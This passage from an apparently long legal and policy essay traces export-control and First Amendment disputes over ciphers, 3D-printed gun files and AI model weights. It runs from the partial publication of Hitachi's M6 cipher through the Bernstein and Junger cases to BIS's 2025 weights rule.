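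A general Japanese ban on publishing cipher specifications would have affected these ciphers too. Hitachi may have obtained permission to publish M8, but the cipher's design suggests a simpler explanation. User-supplied settings determine which operations M8 performs in each round, so Hitachi could publish the whole cipher without revealing the settings in any particular product. The unpublished part of M6 was the set of choices that the companies had made for their own products.

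### How US rules could have applied

The research behind M6 was Japanese, so US export rules would not normally have applied to a paper that Hitachi published in Tokyo.

Intel's involvement gave the United States some authority over the joint design, because Intel would have had to follow US rules when it sent unpublished encryption technology abroad from California. The *DTCP2 Digital Transmission Protection License Agreement* (2022), a contract for a later version of the scheme, identifies DTLA as a Delaware company, so DTLA would probably have had to follow the same rules. However, US rules did not restrict printed descriptions of ciphers, so they cannot explain why nobody published M6 on paper.

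The United States may have had more influence through Japan. In June 1996 RSA Data Security announced that its Japanese affiliate and the telephone company NTT were ready to ship an encryption chip stronger than anything American companies could sell abroad. Opponents of US export controls cited the chip as proof that the controls only helped foreign competitors. McCullagh thought the publicity had almost certainly prompted Japan's tighter rules that autumn, and reported that Japan had given in to US pressure. Jun Takashina, a deputy director at MITI, denied this and told him, "It's our decision." Baker suggested to McCullagh that Japan simply did not want to be at the centre of the dispute.

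The key lengths may also reflect US export rules. Forty bits was the usual US limit for easy export in 1997, whereas Japan had no fixed limit. By November 1999 the cipher in DTCP had a 56-bit key, and the United States had dropped its key-recovery condition for that length a year earlier. An international consortium that included Intel would have had an obvious reason to stay within American limits. However, none of the five companies is on record as having chosen the lengths for that reason, and the widely used DES also had a 56-bit key. Even if US rules determined M6's strength, they would not explain why part of the cipher stayed unpublished.

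### The copy-protection licence

The five companies also had a commercial reason for secrecy. DTLA posts "informational" versions of its specifications on its website. According to DTLA's *DTCP Informational Specifications*, these omit "specific sections and sensitive information" and are unsuitable for building products. A company that wants the full text must sign an agreement and pay a fee. In *DTCP and DTCP2*, DTLA calls the public versions "non-confidential", which implies that the full ones are confidential.

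This arrangement suits a system meant to control how people use recordings they have bought. A DTCP device sends protected films only to other devices that can prove they comply with the scheme, and the licence limits how many copies those devices may make. A manufacturer that could build a compatible device from a public document could ignore these limits. Withholding part of the specification gives manufacturers a reason to sign the licence, and more than 140 hardware and semiconductor companies have signed it.

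The licence explains the secrecy of the product cipher better than export law does. It explains why the omitted details are exactly those a manufacturer needs, why Hitachi was open about ciphers that it did not share with four other companies, and why DTLA still withholds the details long after governments relaxed their encryption controls. The main weakness of this explanation is that DTLA's web pages are much later than the footnote. They show how the scheme came to work, but not what Hitachi was thinking in March 1999, when its probable spokesman mentioned exports but, as far as the footnote records, not licensing.

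Commercial secrecy and export rules may both have been real reasons for withholding parts of M6. If Hitachi kept the details secret for commercial reasons, it would have needed a licence each time it sent them abroad. An employee could then truthfully blame export rules, although the company could have avoided at least some of those rules by publishing the details. The same ambiguity would arise if an AI laboratory left its methods out of a training report and cited export law.

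The evidence indicates only that someone, probably a Hitachi cryptographer, attributed the lack of a full description of M6 to exports. It does not establish that US export rules kept the cipher unpublished. If he meant a particular country's law, it was more likely Japan's, because Hitachi needed MITI's permission to export encryption to any destination. M6 is weak evidence that governments could suppress a cipher specification by law, since no official is known to have ordered Hitachi to withhold anything.

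### What the partial description revealed

Despite the missing details, Kelsey and colleagues found that a large fraction of the M6 family was weak. An outsider with about a hundred messages and their encrypted forms could tell the example cipher's output from random data, which should be infeasible with a sound cipher.

They also estimated the work needed to find the example's 40-bit key. With one known text, an attacker would need about 2^33 (8.6 billion) trial encryptions, compared with 2^40 possible keys. A few dozen known texts would reduce this to about 2^29 (540 million). They called the example's security "extremely low, even for a 40-bit cipher".

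Kelsey and colleagues looked well beyond the one published example and identified the features that made a member of the family vulnerable. They showed that changing the rotation amounts could not make M6 safe against their method, so keeping those amounts secret gave no protection against it. Changing how each round combined its result with the data would have made the cipher much stronger. They also found that MX, the related cipher from 1998, which was designed to have secret numbers inside each round, was open to the same kind of attack whatever those numbers were.

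Hitachi and its partners could use this work too, because they knew which variation they had chosen. They could check it against the published conditions and make the suggested change if necessary. A 40-bit key would still have limited the repaired cipher's security, but Kelsey and colleagues thought the cipher might be good enough in practice, given its modest aims.

### The version in consumer products

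On 4 November 1999 John Gilmore, who had posted Merkle's paper ten years earlier, complained to a cryptography mailing list that the finished scheme combined standard public-key methods with a custom 56-bit block cipher (Gilmore 1999, *Digital Transmission Content Protection*). Wagner, who had written the M6 analysis with two others, replied the same day.

Wagner (1999), in *Re: Digital Transmission Content Protection*, pointed out that DTCP's website named the cipher as M6, but that the exact version in consumer products "remains a secret". The attacks worked on many members of the M6 family but certainly not all, and he did not know whether they worked on this one. He added that practical attacks on modern ciphers were rare, because most published attacks needed unrealistic amounts of data or computing power. Practical attacks on some versions of M6 should therefore worry anyone who relied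 on another version.

*DTCP Specification* (2000), a copy of the companies' web page, attributes the system's security to techniques that experts and hackers had tested over 20 years, "rather than merely how well a certain algorithm can be kept secret". That was a reasonable description of the public-key methods, which followed a published draft standard. It was harder to justify for the block cipher, because independent experts could not test the version in use and had found serious flaws in related ciphers.

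Because the cipher was only partly published, nobody outside the scheme could confirm or dismiss the warning. The companies could not use Wagner's analysis to prove they had chosen a strong version without revealing their choice, and film studios could not learn from the open literature whether the version was weak. DTLA lets a company sign up as an evaluator for a lower fee and read the full specification, so a studio or manufacturer could commission its own review. That review would be less useful to everyone else if the reviewer could not publish the details needed to check it.

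Secrecy also offered limited protection, because attackers did not have to wait for DTLA to publish the cipher once products containing it were on sale. Hackers had recently broken the encryption on DVDs, and Wagner wondered whether the same would happen to DTCP when it became widespread.

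## Bernstein and Junger, and whether their reasoning covers model weights

Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger challenged the same export rules as Phil Karn and had more success. Each persuaded a federal appeals court that source code is speech. Opponents of controls on AI models now rely on their cases, but the court that ruled for Bernstein later withdrew its opinion, and neither court considered anything like a model's weights.

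### Bernstein's request to publish Snuffle

Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he devised an encryption method called Snuffle. The regulations controlled encryption software but not one-way hash functions, the fingerprinting programs that were also on Karn's disk. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd because a programmer could easily build a cipher around a hash function, and he wrote Snuffle partly to demonstrate this. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages. It left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one and compiled the result.

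In June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle. He wanted to post the code to an internet discussion group (Brockmeier, 2003, *Bernstein wins, sort of*). Robinson (1992), who ran the department's Office of Defense Trade Controls, replied that Snuffle was a defence article and needed a licence before export. He described it as "a stand-alone cryptographic algorithm" and added that a commercial program containing it might not need the department's approval, so a finished product could have been easier to export than the algorithm alone.

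Bernstein could not tell whether this answer also covered his academic paper explaining the method. In July 1993 he asked for separate rulings on the paper, the encryption program, the decryption program, an English description of how to use Snuffle, and English instructions for programming a computer to run it. In October the department replied that all five were defence articles. Five months later it told Karn that a printed textbook full of working cipher code was not controlled, yet it still classed Bernstein's paper as a munition. It reversed its position on the paper only in June 1995, four months after he sued, and it kept the programming instructions under control.

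In April 1996, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*. She called Bernstein's paper "speech of the most protected kind", which the government did not dispute, and found it "disquieting" that officials had restricted it for nearly two years. She also held that source code is speech, comparing it with French, German and mathematical equations. In her view, a text's usefulness did not make it any less like speech. She noted that the First Amendment protects the music on a player piano roll, even though the roll directs an instrument rather than a musician.

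Patel even described object code as a language, because it "still contains the text of the source program". But this was an aside, since she said in a note that she did not need to decide whether low-level languages, the kind closest to the machine, were speech.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* reports that in December 1996 Patel held that licensing under the ITAR was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it lacked procedural safeguards. The government had just moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein challenged the department's new rules too. In August 1997 Patel struck them down and barred the government from enforcing them against anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish Snuffle. She then suspended her order while the government appealed.

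### The panel opinion of May 1999

A Ninth Circuit panel upheld Patel's decision by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher, who wrote the opinion, first considered whether Bernstein could challenge the licensing rules as a whole without applying for a licence. The Supreme Court allows such a "facial" challenge when officials have wide discretion over who may speak and the rules are closely enough connected to expression.

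Fletcher readily found that officials had too much discretion. They could refuse any licence they thought inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and the regulations gave them no more specific guidance.

The connection to expression was harder to establish. Fletcher reasoned that people write source code to be read, and that cryptographers use it to state ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. They can also compile the code and test whether the method is secure. Bernstein had submitted many statements from cryptographers and programmers about this practice, and the government offered no evidence against them.

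The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without conveying information to anyone. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot use source code until someone compiles it. More importantly, she rejected the idea that "one drop" of functionality could cancel a text's constitutional protection. She pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give the government the power to license speech.

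Fletcher then applied *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. Under *Freedman*, a licensing system for speech must limit any restraint to a short, specified period and provide prompt judicial review. The censor must also go to court and prove that the speech should be suppressed, although judges disagree about whether this third condition always applies. The export rules gave officials 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. Internal appeals only had to finish "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the final decision. The rules therefore failed the first two conditions, and Fletcher did not need to consider the third.

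Judge Fletcher stressed that the Bernstein ruling was narrow and did not mean that all software is expressive. She gave no opinion on object code, because Snuffle did not include any and nobody had presented evidence that cryptographers used it to express ideas. She also said that efforts to block scientific ideas would strike at the heart of the First Amendment, but that efforts to block encryption products would not.

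In dissent, Judge T.G. Nelson argued that people mostly export encryption source code to give others a working tool, since few people can read it and fewer want to discuss it. He accepted that Bernstein used code to express ideas, and would have let Bernstein argue that the rules violated his own rights. But he did not think occasional expressive use justified striking the rules down for everyone. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher's opinion but acknowledged Nelson's point about the code's function, and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

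### Why the opinion is not binding

The government asked for a rehearing before a larger group of judges. The Ninth Circuit agreed on 30 September 1999, and its order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), withdrew the panel's opinion. Before the rehearing, the January 2000 rules allowed authors to post freely available source code after notifying the government. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) archive lists a March 2000 letter in which Bernstein asked the court to send the case back to Patel so that she could examine the new rules. The court did so in April.

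Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer said that the authorities did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. Judge Patel relied on such assurances when she dismissed the case the following year, according to *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003). She did not decide whether the rules were constitutional, but said Bernstein could return if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement". The case ended with this dismissal, not with the settlement described in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024).

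A published opinion of a federal appeals court normally binds the trial courts in its region and later panels of the same court, but Fletcher's opinion was withdrawn, so it binds no one. Judges may still adopt its reasoning if they find it convincing. Patel's rulings do not bind other judges either, and the regulations she struck down no longer exist in that form.

People nevertheless cite *Bernstein* as if it had settled the matter. EFF, which supported Bernstein's suit, has called the case a landmark that established code as speech. Junger disagreed. In a statement reposted as LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, he pointed out that his own case was the leading one because the appeals court had not withdrawn its ruling.

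### Junger and Corley

Junger taught law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but an electronic copy would need a licence if it included controlled software. The trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that people overwhelmingly export such code "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas".

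The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. They compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can use to communicate. The ruling still binds the federal trial courts in Ohio, Kentucky, Michigan and Tennessee.

The judges in *Junger* said a court should still consider the code's function when weighing the government's reasons for a rule, using the *O'Brien* test that Judge Richey had applied to Karn's disk. They read that test more strictly than Richey had, requiring the government to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way". Richey had refused to consider Karn's point that foreigners could already get the same algorithms, but under *Junger* such a fact could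 matter a great deal.

But Junger did not win the right to post his programs. The judges accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but found that the evidence did not show which should prevail. They sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether Junger could challenge the amended rules.

A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two nearby states, considered a program that decoded the copy protection on DVDs. Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, explains that the judges cited *Bernstein* and agreed that the First Amendment applied to the program's source code. They still upheld an order against distributing it, because they thought the order was aimed at what the program did and that any effect on speech was incidental.

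After *Corley*, proving that a model's weights are speech would force the government to justify a ban on publishing them, but would not by itself defeat the ban.

### The argument that weights are not speech

In 2024 the Commerce Department was reportedly considering export controls on some AI systems. A group of civil society organisations and academics, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, warned officials that controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment. They relied on the source code cases. Rozenshtein replied that those cases support the opposite conclusion.

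Rozenshtein's main argument is that programmers write source code partly so that other people can understand it, whereas weights mainly control what a computer does. He compares the Python code for a toy model with the model's weights. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but even an expert cannot learn anything by reading the weights.

Rozenshtein also rejects the idea that weights are speech because a researcher can learn from them. He borrows from the law professor Orin Kerr, who argued against *Junger* that the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand someone the lock and let them take it apart. If that made the lock speech, every object would be speech about itself, and the First Amendment would cover everything. Rozenshtein would therefore protect code only when its role in expressing ideas outweighs its role in making a machine work.

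Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach a similar view. They work for organisations concerned with AI safety and want governments to be able to stop the release of dangerous models. They argue that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers discuss and refine them in readable text, but that nobody discusses a model parameter by parameter. They liken weights to object code and say the Ninth Circuit denied object code protection, but this is a misreading, because Fletcher expressly left the question open.

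Their comparison is still useful, because Judge Fletcher's main reason for protecting source code in *Bernstein*, that people write it for other people to read, does not apply to weights. *Junger* is no more helpful to a developer. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can, and no comparable group can read weights.

Even Patel's broader reasoning fits weights poorly. She thought object code was speech because it contained a translation of what a programmer had written. A piano roll similarly records a piece that somebody composed. But weights are not a translation of anything a person wrote. Training produces them, and no one chooses the individual numbers. A developer could answer that people chose the data and methods, but the developer can describe those choices in a report without releasing the weights.

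### Replies in defence of weights

In response to the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, EFF argued that code is still speech and that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns as restricting encryption did. It said that software conveys ideas and know-how, that people need such tools to express themselves, and that officials can easily abuse export controls that lack clear and fair standards.

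The claim about ideas is the hardest to apply to weights, for the reasons Rozenshtein gives. A developer might do better to follow Bernstein's use of evidence. Fletcher declined to rule on object code partly because she had no evidence of how cryptographers used it. AI researchers could testify that they share weights so that others can check their findings and study how a model works. Fletcher counted this kind of testing in favour of source code, but treated it as an added benefit of a text that people could already read.

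Such evidence would be more persuasive for some models than for others. A researcher who releases a small model to demonstrate a flaw in a training method resembles Bernstein, whose unfinished program made a scientific and political point. A company that releases a frontier model for millions of people to use is closer to the exporter in Nelson's dissent, who supplies a tool. Rozenshtein accepts that releasing weights could be protected when the release itself sends a message, such as opposition to AI regulation, but he thinks the government could still win under the *O'Brien* test.

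EFF's point about tools does not depend on weights being speech. Rozenshtein concedes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game because a ban would interfere with what players can see and do, even though he thinks the game's object code is unprotected. Mark and Scher likewise think the First Amendment probably protects text that a person uses a language model to produce. A ban on publishing weights could therefore violate the rights of the people who use the model.

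Rozenshtein answers that most people use models through a company's servers and do not need the weights. This answer holds only while such a service remains available to them. It is weaker for people who run open-weight models to avoid sending private material to a company, and weaker still if the government also restricts the service. Users would still have to show that other models did not meet their needs, and a court might treat the burden on them as incidental, as the judges in *Corley* did.

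*Bernstein* most closely supports EFF's complaint about unclear standards. The panel objected to a system in which officials could refuse a licence for almost any reason and take as long as they liked to decide. A licence requirement for weights could have the same defects, but under Fletcher's approach those defects would matter only if the requirement was closely enough connected to expression.

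Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon does not settle whether the reasoning in Bernstein and Junger covers model weights. In 2026, federal courts reached different results on two parallel decisions to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's First Amendment claim was that the government had retaliated against it for its stance on military uses of its models, and a right to criticise the government does not imply a right to publish weights.

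Gun designers have also claimed a right to publish files that direct a machine, and their suits may influence how courts treat model weights. For now, the 1990s cases are better read as not protecting weights as such. Particular researchers and users could still bring claims under them, but a court would need evidence of how those people use the files.

### Training reports

A training report is much easier to classify as protected speech than model weights are. The State Department dropped its claim that Bernstein's paper was subject to export controls, and Judge Patel thought the paper's protection was beyond argument. Judge Fletcher regarded even Bernstein's programming instructions in English as closer to the core of the First Amendment than his code. Rozenshtein argues that weights are not generally protected, but he distinguishes them from the academic research and source code behind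 them.

Mark and Scher therefore conclude that classifying AI research to prevent its publication would be a "classic prior restraint". They suggest that judges might protect corporate research less than academic work, but expect it to get some protection.

A restriction on American laboratories would raise First Amendment concerns even if it applied only to exports. The Ninth Circuit panel noted that the government had not denied, and could not deny, that cutting a speaker off from foreign readers raises such concerns. The rules in *Bernstein* also treated posting code online as an export if foreigners could access it, so they restricted what Americans could publish to each other.

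The government could still try to justify a ban on national security grounds. Fletcher quoted Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case, which allows a ban only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The government had not claimed that Snuffle met this standard. Twenty years earlier, it had made such a claim about the hydrogen bomb and won, at least temporarily.

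### The Progressive and the Atomic Energy Act

In March 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland said he had relied on public information and wanted citizens to be able to debate nuclear weapons. He and the magazine's editors argued that official secrecy gave people a false sense of security.

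The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines "Restricted Data" to include all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless officials have declassified it. *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) explains the government's theory that such information is secret from the start. The government had to show that the article contained Restricted Data and that the publishers had reason to believe the data would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. It did not have to show that anyone had stamped the information secret or leaked it from a government office.

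In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin ruled for the government. Relying partly on a statement from the physicist Hans Bethe, he found that Morland's article contained concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb that were not public. Even where the facts were public, Warren thought Morland had added something by selecting and combining them.

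Warren did not think the article would let an amateur make a weapon. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", he wrote. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the bomb sooner, at a time when only five countries had one. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, which no later court ruling could undo.

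In United States v. Progressive (1979), Judge Robert Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were a history of events at least three years old, and the government had shown little danger from publishing them beyond embarrassment. He said the most important difference was that Congress had passed a statute specifically against disclosing nuclear weapons data.

*The Progressive* is weak authority for censoring anything else. Warren was one trial judge issuing a preliminary order, and no appeals court decided whether he was right. To get that order, the government had to show only that it was reasonably likely to win the case. According to a later opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, the defendants asked Warren to reconsider because the article's three main concepts were already public. A newspaper report, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*,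 records that the government eventually moved to dismiss the injunction. By then the injunction had silenced the magazine for six months and nineteen days, according to *The H Bomb Case*.

To stop publication of a training report in the same way, the government would first need a suitable law. The Export Administration Regulations would be a poor substitute for the Atomic Energy Act because they exclude published technology. Mark and Scher propose the Act as a model for classifying AI research, and argue more generally that Congress would have to pass new laws to authorise such controls.

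The government would then have to identify something in the report that rivals did not already know, which could be difficult if other laboratories had published similar methods or discovered them independently. It would also have to connect the disclosure to a grave and immediate harm. One objection is that a reader of a training report still needs chips, data and skilled staff. Warren's ruling would help the government answer this, because a reader of Morland's article needed a large nuclear industry, and Warren still thought that saving such a reader time was dangerous enough.

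The harm would usually be harder to prove than the time saved. Warren was dealing with a known weapon whose effects nobody disputed. The government would have to show that a particular training method was likely to lead to a comparable disaster, rather than to a better commercial model. Saying that publication would help a foreign competitor would probably not be enough. Warren also did not apply Stewart's word "surely" very strictly, since he relied on what the article "could possibly" allow a country to do, and another judge might demand more.

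Mark and Scher recall that in 1940 physicists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, but could never obtain enough of it. The American physicists withheld their result voluntarily, so the episode shows that secrecy can be effective, but not that the government can constitutionally impose it.

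A trial over secrecy can also risk exposing further secrets. In *The Progressive*, government lawyers said that some of the evidence they had given the court in confidence was more sensitive than Morland's article. A government trying to prove that a training report was dangerous might likewise have to explain which parts mattered most and why.

### Licensing weights with speech safeguards

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. These would give the system a better chance of surviving if a court later decided that weights were speech, and would give developers some protection against arbitrary refusals even if it decided otherwise.

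The *Bernstein* opinion suggests that a licensing law would need to define what makes a model too dangerous to release, instead of leaving officials to judge the national interest. It would need a firm deadline for the decision, including any stage that involved the President, and quick access to court for a developer whose application was denied. The most cautious version would also require the government to start the court case and prove the danger. Mark and Scher similarly think that a licensing system with adequate procedures could survive even if courts found that the First Amendment protected models.

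These safeguards would have drawbacks. Testing a frontier model may take longer than a court would accept for a restraint on speech. If the law treated a missed deadline as permission to publish, a developer could release weights before testing was finished and could not recall them once people had downloaded them. Treating a missed deadline as a refusal would let officials block a release by doing nothing, which is the power the panel objected to in 1999.

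Safeguards of this kind would be difficult to combine with BIS's confidential is-informed letters.

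## Gun files and model weights: two later rules on published files

When Patel dismissed Bernstein's case in 2003, no court had settled whether the government could require a licence to post a working file online. The question arose again over designs for 3D-printed guns, and later over AI models. In 2020 BIS decided that certain gun files would stay under export control even after someone had posted them online. In January 2025 it added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the control list but exempted any weights that had been published. The gun rule is still in force, but BIS never enforced the rule on weights and removed it in November 2026.

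### Defense Distributed

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by law student Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol that a 3D printer could make almost entirely from plastic. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to take the files down while it decided whether they were technical data under the ITAR. The department reasoned, as Meyer had in his 1977 letter about cryptography papers, that publishing something foreigners can read is an export. Wilson complied, but copies were already on file-sharing sites.

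Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing among other things that the licence requirement was a prior restraint. The trial judge refused to suspend the requirement during the case, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed by two votes to one. The majority compared the harm each side would suffer if it lost this ruling but later won the case, without deciding whether the group was likely to win its First Amendment claim. The group would have lost only time, whereas the government could never have recovered files that had been online throughout the lawsuit. Judge Edith Jones dissented because she thought the majority had avoided the central issue of prior restraint.

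Judge Warren had reasoned in much the same way about the hydrogen bomb article. A government trying to stop a release of model weights could use the same argument, because nobody can recall weights after they are released either. But the argument only settles who has to wait during a lawsuit. It also applies to almost any publication, since readers do not forget what they have read. A court that relied on it alone could justify nearly any temporary ban.

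The State Department had won at each stage, but it settled in June 2018. It agreed to exempt the files from the munitions list, to let anyone in the United States use and publish them, and to pay about $40,000 towards the group's costs. The administration was already planning to move ordinary firearms from the ITAR to the looser Commerce Department rules.

Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle on 30 July, and Judge Robert Lasnik blocked the exemption the next day. His objections were mainly procedural. The department had not given Congress the notice the law required, and it had not explained why it no longer considered the files a threat to national security, as it recently had. Lasnik also pointed out that export rules left Americans free to mail or email the files to each other. Wilson promptly began selling them by post. In November 2019 Lasnik struck down the exemption.

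### What section 734.7(c) covers

In January 2020 the two departments issued final rules that moved most civilian firearms to the EAR. The EAR's publication exclusion would have released the gun files from control as soon as someone posted them on a public website. To prevent this, the Bureau of Industry and Security added paragraph (c) to section 734.7, citing national security and foreign policy. The paragraph directly follows the exception for encryption software, which derives from the 1996 clause.

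Under paragraph (c), a file stays subject to the EAR if it is software or technology for producing a firearm or a firearm's frame or receiver (the part that holds the working mechanism). The file must also be on the internet in an electronic format and, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's words, "ready for insertion" into a computer-controlled machine tool, a 3D printer or similar equipment. The paragraph's two example formats are AMF, which describes an object for a 3D printer, and G-code, which lists the movements a machine carries out.

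The paragraph does not cover a gunsmithing manual, a printed drawing, or a file for a stock or a sight. On its wording, it also does not cover a book of G-code, just as the encryption rules did not cover Schneier's printed ciphers. The law firm Wiley's client alert, *Departments of State and Commerce Issue Final Rules Amending Export Regulations*, stressed that an online post would need a licence "only when" the file was ready to go directly into a machine.

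State attorneys general sued again on 23 January 2020. The Arms Control Association's *Controversial Firearms Rules Published* reports that they argued people could easily get round the restrictions on posting. A designer might, for example, post a computer-aided design (CAD) drawing, which readers could convert into printer instructions with free software.

BIS's later guidance closes much of this gap. According to International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate, BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021), BIS treats a file of any type as covered if a program can process it into code that can produce a listed firearm. 3D Printing Industry's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security Imposes EAR Restrictions* adds that this expressly includes CAD files. The guidance is easier to defend as policy than as a reading of the rule, because a drawing that someone still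 has to convert is not obviously "ready for insertion". Judge Fletcher made a similar point about source code in *Bernstein*.

Under the guidance, no licence exception is available for a covered post. Files already online, even those posted years earlier, needed a licence from 26 May 2021, when the rule took effect for them.

BIS grants licences for particular destinations and recipients, and a public web page has neither, so it is hard to imagine a licence for one. A publisher can instead restrict downloads to people in the United States who are not foreign nationals. Defense Distributed did this when it relaunched its file library in 2020 for screened, paying customers.

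### Whether anyone has tested the gun rule

In March 2020 a federal judge in Seattle blocked the transfer of the gun files to Commerce control, but not the rest of the new firearms rules. Thompson Hine's *Transfer of 3D Printed Gun Technology and Software to the EAR* (2021) reports that the Ninth Circuit lifted this order on 27 April 2021. The court held, two to one, that Congress had barred courts from reviewing decisions about what belongs on the munitions list. Richey had applied the same bar to Karn's attempt to have an item removed from the list, and the Ninth Circuit applied it to states that wanted items kept on. According to the Federal Register (2021) notice, everyone had to treat the files as ITAR-controlled until the ruling took formal effect on 26 May.

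That case did not test paragraph (c) against the First Amendment, because the states thought the rule was too weak and nobody asked the Ninth Circuit whether it restricted too much. The Fifth Circuit had avoided the First Amendment issue in 2016, in a case about the ITAR. Defense Distributed's later litigation has largely concerned state law, including a November 2018 New Jersey statute that makes it a crime to distribute such files to most people.

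It is harder to tell how often BIS has enforced the paragraph, because the law keeps licence applications confidential and BIS can close an investigation with a private warning letter. Its guidance does show that it intended to enforce it. The paragraph has also survived a change of policy in 2025, when BIS undid a set of stricter firearms controls from the previous year. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Rescinds Previous Firearms Interim Final Rule* (2025), this essentially restored the position at the end of the first Trump administration. Paragraph (c) dates from that administration, and eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's continuously updated edition of the regulations, still listed it as an exception in August 2026.

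The rule has not kept printable guns off the internet. A designer in Germany released the FGC-9, a carbine, online in 2020, and police in many countries have since seized copies. An American licence requirement could do little to stop a foreigner from publishing abroad.

### ECCN 4E091

Five years after the gun rule, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but it also created a control list entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the bureau explained that it chose to control weights because the other parts of a model were easier to get. Architectures and supporting code were often public or could be reverse engineered, while training new weights took thousands of advanced chips running for months. Someone who obtained the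 weights could also remove a developer's safeguards more easily, and could copy the file without limit.

The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations (individual calculations). BIS used this number as a proxy for capability, which is hard to measure directly, and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

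An exporter needed a licence to send such weights to any country. BIS would presume approval for 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, and denial for everywhere else. A licence exception let companies with headquarters in the United States or an allied country store weights in most other countries if they met security conditions. These companies also did not need licences to share weights with their own foreign employees, so a laboratory in California would not face the deemed-export problem. The rule placed no new restrictions on customers who used a model through an app or programming interface.

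The weights of a foreign company's model were also subject to the EAR if the model was above the threshold and had been trained on chips that fell under US rules. In the 1990s, by contrast, US rules would not normally have applied to a cipher that Hitachi designed in Tokyo.

But the entry applied only to closed weights, because it excluded weights that were "published" under section 734.7(a), the ordinary publication exclusion. Two further provisions followed from this choice.

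Under the 2025 BIS rule, an exporter did not need a licence for a closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on a set of common benchmarks. The threshold could therefore rise above 10^26 whenever someone published a stronger model, even a foreign one. Counting foreign models reversed the 1996 approach to encryption, under which foreign availability made no difference. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than a published one.

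The other provision let companies adapt an open model in private. Their new weights stayed outside the entry if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the moving threshold, whichever was higher. A quarter of the threshold is the higher limit once the threshold passes 8 × 10^25 operations.

The table applies these tests to an American developer who wants to send weights to a Brazilian company.

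| Model | Weights | Licence under 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with 5 × 10^25 operations | Secret | Not needed |
| Trained with 3 × 10^26, ahead of every open model | Secret | Needed, with a presumption of denial |
| The same model | Posted for anyone to download | Not needed |
| Trained with 3 × 10^26, after an open model has raised the threshold to 4 × 10^26 | Secret | Not needed |
| An open model that the developer has trained for another 10^25 | New version kept secret | Not needed |

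As the second and third rows show, BIS would probably have stopped the developer from giving the file to one company in São Paulo, but would have let it publish the file to everyone.

### Why BIS exempted published weights

BIS gave several reasons for this. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. Small research groups used open weights to study safety and defend against cyberattacks. Small companies used them to build products, such as foreign-language translation, that required expertise the leading developers did not have. Wide access also let governments and independent researchers look for dangers. BIS concluded that "for now" these benefits outweighed the risks, and promised to keep monitoring both.

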